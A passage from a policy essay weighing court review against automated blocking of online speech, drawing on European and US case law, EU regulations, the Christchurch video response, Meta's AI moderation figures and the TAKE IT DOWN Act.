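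The judge struck down the law and would still have objected to its procedure if the state had used court orders throughout. Under the law, a judge could issue an order without hearing from the publisher and needed to find only probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Relying on *Freedman* and *Bantam Books*, the ruling required a final decision after a hearing with both sides present. The state argued that a provider could contest the order at its own criminal trial. But the speech would already be blocked by then, and a provider has little incentive to defend a website it has no business relationship with.

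WorldCom was the only provider that insisted on a court order, and its case offers evidence both for and against requiring one. Before going to court, the attorney general's office hired a doctor to confirm that the people in the images were minors, which it had not done for any informal notice. Officials checked their evidence more carefully when they knew a judge would see it. But the order named five web pages and left the method of blocking to the company. WorldCom got three of the pages removed by contacting their hosts, and blocked the other two by IP address across its North American network. Any innocent site that shared those addresses was also blocked under the judge's order.

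### Three cases in Strasbourg

In Turkey, a court widened a block from one website to an entire hosting service. In June 2009 a criminal court in the city of Denizli ordered the website blocked because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The next day the telecoms directorate told the court that the only way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, which hosted the website, and the court agreed. This also blocked the site where Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), he said he had asked the Denizli court to block only the offending page. The court refused, citing the directorate's advice. The authorities dropped the original prosecution in March 2011 because they could not identify the accused, but 13 months later Yıldırım still could not open his site.

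Turkish law set deadlines as tight as any in *Freedman*. A prosecutor who blocked a site in an emergency had to ask a judge for approval within 24 hours, and the judge had another 24 hours to rule. But no rule required the judge to consider a narrower block or the harm to other sites. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of free expression and called for "tight control over the scope of bans and effective judicial review".

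This demand is weaker than the American one because the review can come after the block. In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque listed eleven minimum criteria for a blocking law, including a time limit, notice with reasons to the people affected, and an appeal to a court. Under these criteria, each country can choose the authority that issues the order.

In a second Turkish case, before the 2007 presidential election, a court temporarily barred the newspaper *Cumhuriyet* from reprinting a quotation about ending the secular system that was attributed to Abdullah Gül, a candidate. The order lasted more than ten months, though even a few weeks would have been too long for a quotation relevant to an election. In *Cumhuriyet Vakfı and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights objected that the order had no clear scope or time limit, that the Turkish court had given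 no reasons, and that the newspaper had no chance to respond before the ban took effect.

Russia blocked websites without going to a judge. In December 2012 its drug-control agency ruled against a website of humorous folk tales about cannabis, and the telecoms regulator put the site's IP address on the national blocklist. Vladimir Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing, shared that address and became unreachable. The Russian government said the block lasted until the following March. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) that no court or other independent body had approved the block, nobody had notified Kharitonov, and he never saw the decision or the reasons for it. The regulator did not have to check who else used the address, although it could have found out with a common lookup tool. When Kharitonov sued, the Russian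 courts checked only that the regulator had formally complied with the law.

A Slovak research organisation that intervened in the case told the Strasbourg court that Russia was blocking about 6.5 million internet resources in June 2017, and that 97 per cent of them were collateral damage. The figures are the organisation's own, but the judges accepted that millions of sites remained blocked only because they shared an address.

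Better targeting would not have solved every problem with the Russian system. Voorhoof (2020) distinguishes collateral blocking, as in Kharitonov's case, from the excessive blocking of a whole site for one page or file in *ECtHR*, a summary of four Russian judgments from the same day. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered a site that stayed blocked after the prohibited item was gone. A judge who reviews a block only once will miss that kind of error.

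### France changes its answer

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, has moved some way from requiring a judge to decide first. In 2009 it held that only a judge could cut off a person's internet access for copyright infringement, as the Strasbourg judges noted in *Yıldırım*. In June 2020 it struck down most of a law on online hate. One provision would have given websites an hour to remove terrorist content or child abuse images at the administration's demand, with up to a year in prison for failing to comply. The council objected that the administration alone decided what was illegal, that a legal challenge would not suspend the demand, and that an hour was too short to get a ruling from a judge.

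Two years later, in August 2022, the council accepted a law that applied the European Union's rules on terrorist content, which also give platforms an hour to comply. This time the order had to state reasons, and an independent member of the media regulator received a copy and could challenge it in court. The platform or the author could also ask an administrative court to annul the order, and the court had to rule within 72 hours.

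The French law's timetable is close to the New York one the American justices had admired, and it is prompt enough for *Freedman*. But the content still comes down before any judge has seen it. A judge will review the order only if someone challenges it, which puts the burden of going to court on the wrong side. Whether this is a reasonable compromise depends largely on whether anyone sues. A platform rarely has much reason to, and an author may learn of the order too late.

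### Too many posts for the judges

Courts cannot hear millions of cases. If a classifier blocks 10,000 posts a day and a judge needs 15 minutes for each, a judge who sits for six hours a day can decide 24. The country would need 417 judges doing nothing else, and 15 minutes is very little time for a hearing with both sides present.

Courts could reduce the caseload by hearing only the cases that speakers contest. If two per cent of speakers contest, nine judges are enough. But a speaker's silence does not mean that the post was unlawful, as Silverstein's returned books show, and treating silence as consent puts the burden of starting the case back on the speaker.

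Some supporters would accept the limited capacity of the courts and let the state block only what judges have time to hear. Some fraud and incitement would then stay online until a court heard the cases, as would also happen with a shortage of officials.

### Judges who approve without looking

The Denizli court had time to think and still adopted the directorate's advice. In a more recent example, a commercial court in Barcelona ruled in December 2024 that LaLiga, the Spanish football league, and the telecoms group Telefónica could have internet providers block IP addresses that carried pirated matches. Many of the addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which serves large numbers of unrelated websites from shared addresses. From February 2025, many Spanish users could not reach ordinary businesses' sites on match days. In March 2025 the same court rejected requests from Cloudflare and RootedCON,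 a cybersecurity group, to annul the order.

The judge had authorized a procedure, and the league then supplied the addresses to block as the season went on. In effect, a private company with a commercial interest in blocking chose the targets under a court's authority, so the order lacked the independence that was supposed to justify going to court.

Supporters can fairly reply that neither the court in Denizli nor the one in Barcelona held a full hearing, because the people whose sites went down had no say before the block. An advocate for those sites could have told either judge that thousands of them shared the target's address. This is a good argument for inviting hosts to the hearing and requiring the applicant to disclose likely side effects. Those changes would help less when the judge defers to the government, as judges in many countries do on national security.

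### Ruling on a list or a category

A court can rule once on a file, a list or a category, let software apply the ruling, and supervise the results, rather than judge posts one at a time. This works well for exact copies. One hearing on an abuse video can settle the status of a million copies, and EU law already allows a court to order a platform to remove posts identical to one the court has found defamatory.

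A court judges less of the speech being blocked when its ruling is more general. A court that rules on a propaganda video has seen the video, but not a reporter's caption explaining it. If it rules on a web address, the page may have changed by next month. In Pennsylvania, the Center for Democracy and Technology bought an address that AOL had blocked and put up a site about the lawsuit. The federal District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania likened such blocking to banning a newspaper's future issues because of its past ones. A court that rules on a category, such as praise for a banned group, has seen none of the posts. Its ruling is close to a law, and the classifier decides whether each post fits the category.

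Supervision can make up for some of this. The court could make every authorization expire after a few months, require a log of all blocks, and appoint a lawyer to argue for absent speakers. It could also review a random sample of blocked posts. Suppose five judges examine 100 of the day's 10,000 blocked posts and find that eight were lawful. The best estimate is 800 wrongful blocks that day, although the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 400 or 1,400. The court could then order the ministry to raise the threshold or switch the system off.

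The court can estimate from a sample how many people the system has wrongly silenced, but it can identify only the eight in the sample. They get their posts back, while the other 792 or so have to sue, as the exhibitors did in Maryland.

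## The case for automatic blocking of some content under strict conditions

People who take the middle position think the procedure for blocking should depend on the content. If a judge or an official must decide every block, the state has to handle a copy of an abuse image in the same way as a joke about the president. They would let software block material before anyone has looked at it only if the material is easy to identify, waiting for a person would do serious harm, and mistakes can be corrected quickly. They want a person or a court to decide first in all other cases.

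### Choosing which mistakes to make

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that anyone who applies a rule to millions of posts will make mistakes, and so has to choose how many to accept and of which kind. In March 2020, Facebook banned ads for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its software then hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' ads kept running. A stricter setting would have stopped more scammers but also hampered more volunteers. In the last three months of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts, so even a 1% error rate would have meant about a million mistakes.

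Legislators make the same choice, though they rarely admit it, when they set short deadlines that push platforms to remove too much. Douek complains that such laws are based on the assumption that platforms could remove only harmful content if they tried harder. She wants the choice made openly, with reasons and error rates that outsiders can dispute.

Courts also choose between errors. When the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor in *Freedman*, it accepted that some unlawful films would be shown so that fewer lawful ones would be banned.

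The main objection is that this approach trades away individuals' rights. A right is supposed to protect a person even when ignoring it would benefit everyone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that weighing a right against other interests denies it altogether. On this view, a volunteer whose post disappears because someone accepted a certain rate of error has been sacrificed for other people's benefit.

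Simple arithmetic shows why the objection is serious. Let *p* be the probability that a post is unlawful, *d* the harm of leaving an unlawful post up until a person can check it, and *w* the harm of wrongly blocking a lawful one. A ministry that wants to minimize total harm should block the post when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *d*). But the ministry itself chooses how to rate these harms. If it rates the harm of delay at 99 times the harm of a wrongful block, it should block anything with more than a one per cent chance of being unlawful. It could then block almost 99 lawful posts for each unlawful one and still claim to have reduced harm.

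Douek replies that platforms already balance speech against other interests, whether or not they say so, and that no legal system guarantees a correct decision. A decision-maker who balances these interests can still presume that speech matters more, prefer milder measures such as labels and warning screens, and refuse to use a tool whose errors do too much harm.

Douek is writing about platforms, and her replies are good ones for them. They are less convincing for a state, because a state can decline to run a system that makes millions of decisions about speech. Douek also calls government involvement in the details of speech control "inherently suspect". A supporter of automatic state blocking who borrows her argument needs a limit that no claim of harm can override, such as a minimum accuracy for any filter.

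### A filter that can tell the difference

The EU's Court of Justice set a limit of this kind in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), a case about copyright law. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringements unless they obtain licences or make "best efforts" to keep out works that the owners have identified. Poland asked the court to annul the central part of this rule, arguing that algorithms would block uploads before anyone had seen them and that lawful material would be lost.

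The court agreed with much of this. Platforms that receive large numbers of uploads have to check them automatically. The judges noted that no valid alternative currently seemed to exist, according to IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022). They also accepted that such checks restrict free expression, so they had to decide whether the restriction was proportionate.

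The CJEU upheld Article 17 because its two main duties differ in strength. Vargas Penagos explains that a platform only has to make its best efforts to stop infringing uploads, but it must actually keep lawful ones available. If it cannot do both, the duty to protect lawful uploads should prevail. The court therefore ruled out "measures which filter and block lawful content when uploading". A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so might block lawful communications, is incompatible with free expression. The court also relied on other safeguards, including exceptions for quotation, criticism and parody, a ban on general monitoring, and access to human review and the courts.

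The ruling does not allow platforms to block every possible match and wait for complaints, which is the cheapest way to run a filter. Some legal scholars conclude that a platform must presume an upload lawful unless it is manifestly infringing. The ruling also excludes automatic blocking where software cannot distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A program that can recognize ten seconds of a song but cannot detect that the clip is part of a parody may flag the upload for someone to check, but should not block it.

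The weak point in the court's standard is the word "adequately". No filter is free of errors, so the court must have meant to tolerate some, but it did not say how many or who should measure them. The standard also permits more automation as software improves, so a successor to a filter that failed in 2022 might pass.

People can also exploit a filter that matches content correctly. In 2021, a police officer in Oakland, California, played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" aloud while activists were filming him, and told them they could record all they wanted but the video could not go on YouTube. A copyright filter would have identified the song correctly, but it would also have suppressed a recording of a public official's conduct. Supporters of the middle position therefore have to consider what else a matching file contains.

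### Copies of a post that a court has banned

An earlier CJEU case, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), concerned a defamatory post about a politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, that an Austrian court had already examined. The CJEU allowed national courts to order the removal of identical posts, whoever uploads them, and posts with an equivalent meaning. For equivalent posts, the order must specify the person concerned, the circumstances of the original infringement and the equivalent content. It must not require the platform to make an "independent assessment", which the CJEU thought automated search tools would avoid.

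Suppose a court has banned the sentence "Minister Berg stole the flood money". A program can easily find exact copies. The order could also cover equivalent statements, such as "Berg pocketed the flood relief". But the newspaper headline "Court bans claim that Minister Berg stole the flood money" contains every banned word and is a lawful report of a public ruling. To tell these apart, someone has to decide what counts as equivalent and what counts as reporting, and build those decisions into the software. Vargas Penagos objects that the platform is then still making its own assessment, just earlier and for all posts at once. This objection is sound and a good reason to limit automatic removal to identical copies, though even those can appear inside a news report.

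Software also has to check everyone's posts to find the copies, although EU law prohibits a general duty to monitor. The CJEU in effect treats monitoring as specific if its purpose is specific, even when the software scans everything.

In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, spoke more favourably of filters, saying that some automatic filtering or later moderation was desirable. French courts had convicted a politician over hateful comments that other people left on his Facebook page. The European Court wanted such comments removed quickly, even if no victim had complained.

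This passage gives supporters of automatic blocking only limited support, because it covers only *clearly* unlawful comments and moderation after posting would satisfy it without a filter. The same court's earlier rulings are also mixed. In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), it accepted that Estonia could hold a news site liable for hateful comments that the site's word filter had missed and that stayed online for six weeks. Two dissenting judges warned that this amounted to a blanket prior restraint. Less than a year later, in a Hungarian case, the court said that expecting websites to foresee unlawful comments would demand "excessive and impracticable forethought".

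### One hour for terrorist content

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, has separate rules for orders and for detection.

A competent authority in any member state can order a platform to remove a particular item within one hour. The authority need not be a court. If an official has examined the item, this is not a fully automated block. The platform does not need a detector, because the order identifies the content, but it does need a person or program ready to act at any hour.

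Once a platform has received at least two such orders within 12 months, the authority can declare it "exposed to terrorist content". The platform must then take specific measures against that content, such as adding staff or making it easier for users to report material. It chooses the measures and does not have to use automated tools or monitor everything. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, originally proposed requiring platforms to stop removed material from being uploaded again, but the final regulation leaves this out. A platform that uses automated tools must provide human oversight and verification to avoid removing lawful content.

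Vargas Penagos reads this last rule as requiring a person to check the software's decision before it takes effect. Yet he reports that Meta says it matches uploads against known files so that terrorist content never reaches Facebook or Instagram. Nobody can verify every match and still stop the uploads instantly, so Meta's practice fits the rule only if the verification can take place when an analyst adds the original file to the list. The words "human oversight and verification" could cover a check of each match or a check of the original file, but if only the original file were checked, nobody would have read the reporter's caption before the software removed her clip.

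The regulation does give her one important protection by requiring the platform to keep removed material for six months, or longer if a review is under way, so it can restore her clip if she wins. But the legal scholar Eugénie Coche, cited by Vargas Penagos, warns that the definition of terrorist content is broad. Platforms may also remove a post under their own terms even if an authority was wrong to call it terrorist content.

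### Orders, reasons and complaints

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law for online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It covers all kinds of illegal content and treats state orders differently from platforms' own decisions.

If an authority orders the removal of the reporter's clip, Article 9 requires the order to state its legal basis, explain why the clip is illegal, say where to find it and which countries the order covers, and tell her how to challenge it. Article 9 concerns specific items, so an instruction to remove "all praise of the group" would not qualify.

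If the platform removes the clip on its own initiative, Article 17 requires it to give her reasons. The platform must state the facts it relied on, name the law or company rule it says she broke, and say whether software made the decision. She then has six months to complain under Article 20. The platform must handle her complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and may not decide it by automated means alone.

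The DSA therefore lets software make the first decision and brings in a person only if the speaker complains. Even then, "supervision" might not require anyone to watch the clip. A committee of the European Parliament had proposed a much stricter rule that would have banned upload filters except against bots and against content that a court or qualified staff had already classified as manifestly illegal. It would also have required human review of the filters' removals. This proposal matched the middle position almost exactly, but the final act did not include it.

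Few removals are based on a finding that the content is illegal. Kaushal and colleagues, in a study that Vargas Penagos discusses, analysed 131 million restrictions that platforms had reported to an EU database. The platforms cited their own terms for 99.8 per cent of them and illegality for 0.2 per cent. Some of the posts restricted under the platforms' terms were probably also illegal, since a platform that fears liability can avoid a legal argument by citing its own rules.

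### The unfinished law on child abuse images

Known images of child sexual abuse are the easiest case for automatic blocking, yet EU lawmakers have failed to agree on how platforms should find them. In 2022, the Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to run detection software. The Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its own two years later and deliberately left out mandatory detection, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The Council's text kept removal orders and a new EU Centre. Eurochild, which campaigns for children's rights, regretted the loss of the detection duty but noted that the text would permanently allow companies to search voluntarily.

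A temporary law had allowed that voluntary detection in the meantime, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the Parliament voted 311 to 228 on 26 March against extending it. According to Gazette.ie's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, warned that up to 80 per cent of investigations into child sexual abuse rely on companies' reports.

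*No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reported on 29 June that negotiators had reached compromises on almost the entire regulation but not on detection. Talks were to continue under Ireland's Council presidency, which runs until the end of the year.

The deadlock is mainly about surveillance. To find an abuse image in private messages, software has to scan the messages of people who have done nothing wrong. A person can oppose that and still support the automatic blocking of a known image on a public website. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that in May the negotiators separately discussed duties to remove, block and delist such material.

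### Safeguards still missing

Vargas Penagos concludes that platforms should use upload filters only in exceptional circumstances, and finds several gaps in the EU's protections. For example, the terrorist-content regulation is the only law he examines that clearly specifies how long a platform must keep removed material. Users can take a dispute under the Digital Services Act to an independent settlement body, but no rule requires the platform to preserve the post during the dispute, so a user could win after the platform has deleted it.

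Even if she wins, she could get nothing, because the settlement bodies' decisions do not bind the platform. The bodies have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the case is complex. The DSA does not specify what law they should apply, so it is unclear whether they can rule on free expression or only on the platform's own terms.

Journalists have some extra protection under the European Media Freedom Act. Before a large platform restricts a recognized media service for breaking its terms, it must give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. It must also give priority to the outlet's complaints. But the settlement bodies and regulators have no duty to hear urgent news cases first, although Vargas Penagos thinks human rights law calls for one. A freelancer who has not declared herself a media service may get none of these protections.

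Other gaps concern the filters themselves. Vargas Penagos argues that a court order imposing a filter should expire or be open to review, and that platforms should regularly check how well their filters work and how often the filters make mistakes. People who review a removal also need to see audits and error rates to tell whether a mistake was isolated. At present, even the reasons given for individual removals are often poor. Kaushal and colleagues found that most were very short and appeared to have been generated automatically.

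Of these omissions, error rates matter most for the middle position, because a court cannot apply the CJEU's test if nobody outside the platform knows how often a filter blocks lawful speech.

### An abuse image, a propaganda video and an insult

A graded test can combine these ideas. It allows an automatic block only if a qualified person has already judged the same content or software can reliably judge it. The judgment must not depend on the caption or the speaker, and the harm of waiting for a person to review the content must clearly exceed the harm of a mistaken block. The state must also notify the speaker, correct errors quickly and publish how often they happen.

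Software may block an exact copy of a known abuse image at upload, even though nobody has looked at that particular upload. Someone has already examined the original, and no caption makes it lawful to publish. Delay does great harm, because every viewing injures the victim again and nobody can recall saved copies. A mistaken block usually deprives an innocent uploader of one picture for a short time.

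Automatic blocking could still go wrong if the software matches too loosely. According to Douek, when the internet company Cloudflare offered its customers a scanning tool, it let each of them set the threshold for a match and warned that too many false alarms could overwhelm the people who deal with reports. The software should automatically block only content that meets a strict threshold and send looser matches to a person.

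The list may also contain a mistake. Facebook once removed "The Terror of War", the photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. If an official put that picture on a state list, software would delete it from every history lesson in the country. A second person, independent of the police, should therefore confirm each entry, and removing an entry should restore every copy the software deleted. The Panafrican News Agency (2025) reports that the planned EU Centre would keep a database of abuse indicators for companies to use, so the same safeguards should apply there.

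Nobody has yet judged a new video, and the same footage can be terrorist propaganda or news reporting. Software may find the video, translate it and move it to the front of the review queue, but in most cases a person should decide before the state blocks it. An ordinary recruitment video does little extra harm in the hour a review takes, and a warning screen can reduce that harm further, while a wrongful block could make a news report worthless.

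Footage of an attack still in progress can spread so quickly that a decision to block it an hour later comes too late. After the 2019 massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, people altered the killer's video to evade detection and uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions to Facebook. For such footage, the rules could allow software to withhold a new video for an hour, after which it would reappear automatically unless a person had watched it and confirmed the block. The automatic release matters more than the exact length of the hold, because it ends the block when the authority has too few reviewers, instead of making the speaker wait for one.

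Even this narrow power is risky, because a government could describe a violent police operation as an attack in progress and suppress the first footage of it. The law would have to define precisely what counts as an emergency, and an independent body should review every hold afterwards, including those that lapsed.

The test rules out automatically blocking **a post that insults a minister**. Whether the post is unlawful may depend on whether it makes a factual claim, whether the claim is true, and how much abuse a politician has to tolerate. Waiting for a decision does limited harm, since the minister can reply in public and sue for damages. A mistaken block suppresses criticism of the people who run the blocking system. Because an official is not neutral about insults to the government, a court should hear both sides before anything is blocked.

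A classifier that perfectly predicted how courts would rule on every insult would not change this result, because ministers would still control when to switch it on and which insults to search for. If a court finds a post unlawful, software may look for identical copies, but a person should check whether each one repeats the insult or reports on the case.

The test works only if the government cannot move a post from one category to another. A minister who wants an insult removed within the hour has an incentive to call it terrorist propaganda. An independent body therefore has to control both the categories and the list of files, with the power to refuse the minister's requests.

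## The case for automatic blocking at speed and scale

The middle position leaves most new material online until a person has judged it. Officials and victims' advocates who want more automation object that this delay harms victims. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's technology ministry, made this point in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) while defending a new three-hour deadline for removals. Discussing sexualized images of real people made with the chatbot Grok, he said that if a platform takes such content down after 36 hours, "the damage is done". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, likewise warns parents in an agency video that intimate images "can spread quickly and cause real harm".

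Supporters also point out that people upload more than any workforce could read, that human reviewers apply the same rule unevenly, and that the worst material makes reviewers ill. They argue that if an elected parliament has banned something, the government is entitled to make the ban work.

### Seventeen minutes in Christchurch

The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 broadcast the killings on Facebook for 17 minutes. The live video drew fewer than 200 views, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, according to *Update on New Zealand* by Facebook's deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019). By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views and someone had put a copy on a file-sharing site.

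Facebook then made a fingerprint of the video and used software to remove matching copies. In the first 24 hours, it stopped more than 1.2 million copies at upload, about 14 a second, and deleted some 300,000 more that had got through. No court could have ruled on uploads at that rate. Politicians and analysts still accused the platforms of acting too slowly and doing too little to stop the uploads, according to DW's *New Zealand's Ardern wants answers from Facebook*.

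But the software did not recognize the original. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen explained for Facebook that such attacks are so rare that the company had too few examples to train a classifier. Rosen added that a looser setting might have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among them. Facebook acted after the New Zealand police contacted it, and software blocked copies once people had identified the video. So the 1.2 million blocked uploads mainly support removing copies automatically, which the middle position already allows.

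Today's models would have a much better chance of recognizing an attack as it happened. This is the strongest case for the argument from speed, because only a decision within those 17 minutes could have kept viewers from saving the video. An instant human decision after the first complaint might still have come too late.

Fast removal also had a drawback. Facebook banned the video even for people who shared it to raise awareness, and banned excerpts in news reports. Rosen acknowledged that some people had posted it to denounce the violence. Software could work so quickly partly because Facebook had decided to ban the video regardless of context.

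### More posts than people

In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst gives the volume of speech as the main reason for using AI. Users were posting 500 million tweets and uploading more than 700,000 hours of YouTube video a day. Watching each day's video once would take 87,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Even critics have largely accepted this. In April 2020, EFF argued that the automated moderation companies adopted during the pandemic had to be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) titled their article for EFF *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

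The volume of uploads means that software has to do the searching, but people could still make the decisions, because they would judge only what the software found. Suppose it flagged one tweet in a thousand, or 500,000 a day. If each tweet took five minutes to judge and each official read for six hours a day, a ministry would need about 7,000 officials. A large country could afford that, although it might prefer not to, and some supporters of human decisions want blocking to be expensive.

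The number of copies overstates how much human review is needed. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video, but there were only about 800 different versions. At a minute per version, 80 reviewers could have checked them all in around ten minutes and left the copies to software.

Generated images weaken this reply. According to The Record, Grok posted millions of "nudified" images, which show real people as if undressed. Software can make a new picture of the same victim as easily as it can copy an old one, and the old picture's fingerprint may not match the new one. If people produce millions of different abusive images, requiring a person to review each one before it is blocked will leave many online. The argument from volume is strong here, and it will get stronger as generating images gets cheaper.

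### Tired reviewers

A moderator may remove a post in the morning and leave an identical one up at the end of a long shift. Supporters of automation think speakers deserve more equal treatment, and Meta now has figures to support them. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta's tests since March found that language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people in enforcing its policies and caught 10 per cent more violations. Meta has already handed about half of its human moderation requests to such models. Meta (2026) also promises fewer "over-enforcement mistakes", the wrongful removals that worry free-speech groups.

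These figures measure how well the models apply Meta's own rules, not a country's criminal law. Feerst's deeper objection is that people do not agree on what counts as hate speech. A classifier can be accurate about whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin because people can agree on the answer. But if 50 people cannot settle whether a post breaks a rule, Feerst argues, a machine will only produce the same disputed outcomes faster and in greater numbers.

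A model can provide some of the predictability that a supreme court provides when it settles a disputed law. People still disagree about the law, but they know that the next case should come out the same way. However, a court publishes its interpretation and hears arguments against it, whereas a model's interpretation may come from an engineer's wording. Consistency is therefore a good reason to automate once a public body has settled what the rule means, but before that, a consistent system applies one unexamined opinion to everyone.

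The harm to reviewers is well documented. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and studied a smaller group in the United States. In both groups, questionnaire scores indicated probable post-traumatic stress disorder in about a quarter of moderators and depression in more than 40 per cent. In the American group, clinical interviewers also found much more severe trauma symptoms among moderators than among data labellers and technical-support workers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) warns that some of the psychological harm may be irreversible.

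Gauthier and colleagues report that not only exposure but also workplace culture, continuing stress and ways of coping predicted symptoms. They recommend limits on daily exposure and better support. Automation may also shift some of the harm to the people who label examples for the software. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, most of them work in regions where pay is low, and many report getting no psychological support.

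It would be cruel to make people watch a video of the same murder thousands of times to confirm a match that a digital fingerprint already shows. Reviewers' welfare is a very strong argument for automatically blocking copies and a fairly strong one for automatically blocking new footage of violence or abuse. It doesn't justify automatically blocking a joke about the president, because reading one does an official no harm.

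### The Take It Down Act

American law now puts the argument from speed into practice. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including realistic fakes. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

A person shown in such an image, or someone authorized to act for her, may send the platform a notice. It must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. No judge or official has to see the notice first. The law does not cover internet providers or email services.

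Acting on the victim's word makes sense because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. She usually knows, and a judge would have to ask her anyway. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, although highly critical of the law, describes how prompt removal could help victims, who fear that anyone who looks them up will find the images, including employers, universities and new partners.

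The same procedure works for someone who lies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that platforms need not verify the claim or even the claimant's identity. The Act has no penalty for knowingly false notices and, unlike American copyright law, no procedure for the uploader to object and have the material restored.

Platforms also have a financial reason to comply with every notice. Ignoring a valid one can cost up to $53,088, while the Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith because its publication appeared to be unlawful. If a platform thinks a doubtful notice has only a one per cent chance of being valid, leaving the image up still has an expected cost of about $531 at the maximum penalty, which is more than almost any single image is worth to it.

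The Act does not require software to make the decision, and 48 hours is long enough for a person to review the content. The deadline still encourages automation. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls the period short and recommends automated detection and matching tools that can find altered copies.

The FTC enforces the removal duty. In May it reminded at least 15 large companies of their obligations and announced a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no removal process, although it said in the letter that this was not a formal finding. In September the agency was still explaining to victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No platform appears to have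 been sued or fined under the removal duty by early December.

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by an American group that campaigned for the law, celebrates the seizure of two websites that distributed fake sexual images. It also reports the first conviction, of a man who pleaded guilty in April to publishing such images. These cases show that prosecutors can use the Act, but they provide little evidence on whether removal on notice works. Assessing that would require figures on how many notices platforms receive and reject, and how many decisions they later reverse. Techdirt asked the companies to publish these figures, but the Act does not require it.

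### A vote of 409 to 2

The House of Representatives passed the Act by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it without opposition, according to Legisletter's *S. 146*. Supporters can fairly argue that a law with that much backing should not fail because nobody has time to carry it out. NCOSE argues that "a law is only as good as its enforcement". If officials leave a ban unenforced for lack of staff, they in effect overrule the voters who wanted it.

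But legislators vote for a ban's exceptions as well as the ban, so a filter that removes what they meant to allow fails to carry out part of what they voted for. For example, the criminal part of the Act excludes images that are a matter of public concern and protects people who share an image in good faith to report a crime. The removal section does not repeat these exceptions, and EFF warns that it covers a much broader category of images. A journalist could therefore post an image lawfully and still have it removed after a notice.

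A majority also has to accept limits on how it enforces its laws. Parliaments ban theft by large majorities, yet the accused still get trials. The democratic argument is a good reason to pay for more reviewers, faster courts and better software, but not to deny a speaker a hearing, because the constitution that gives the legislature power to ban speech also limits how it may do so.

### Cricket clips and opinions

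Singh thinks three hours is generous. He told ThePrint that removal "can be done instantly", because platforms already remove copyrighted clips within minutes. If someone uploads footage of the batsman Virat Kohli scoring a century, he said, "there is no complaint necessary" for platforms to remove it.

Once a government has identified a post, a platform can withhold it in seconds. One industry expert told ThePrint that during elections companies "click the link and take it down". But the Broadband India Forum, whose members include Google and Meta, objected that a request normally goes through several internal checks and approvals. Instant removal leaves no time for those checks, so the platform can't catch an official's mistake before the post disappears.

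The comparison works much less well for finding and judging content. The owner of a cricket broadcast supplies a reference file, and software checks whether part of an upload matches it. The same method works for a known intimate image or a video that a court has banned. No reference file exists for a new accusation against a minister, so software would have to determine what the words mean, whether they are true and whether the law protects them. A platform's success at matching files is poor evidence that it can make those judgments.

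Copyright matching also catches parodies and news reports, so a government that cites it as a model should copy both its speed and the right to object that uploaders have under American law.

### How far urgency stretches

When someone posts live video of an attack or a private intimate image, one saved copy can make the harm permanent, replies do not repair it, and the public rarely needs to see the material itself. A law could define a small class of such material fairly precisely.

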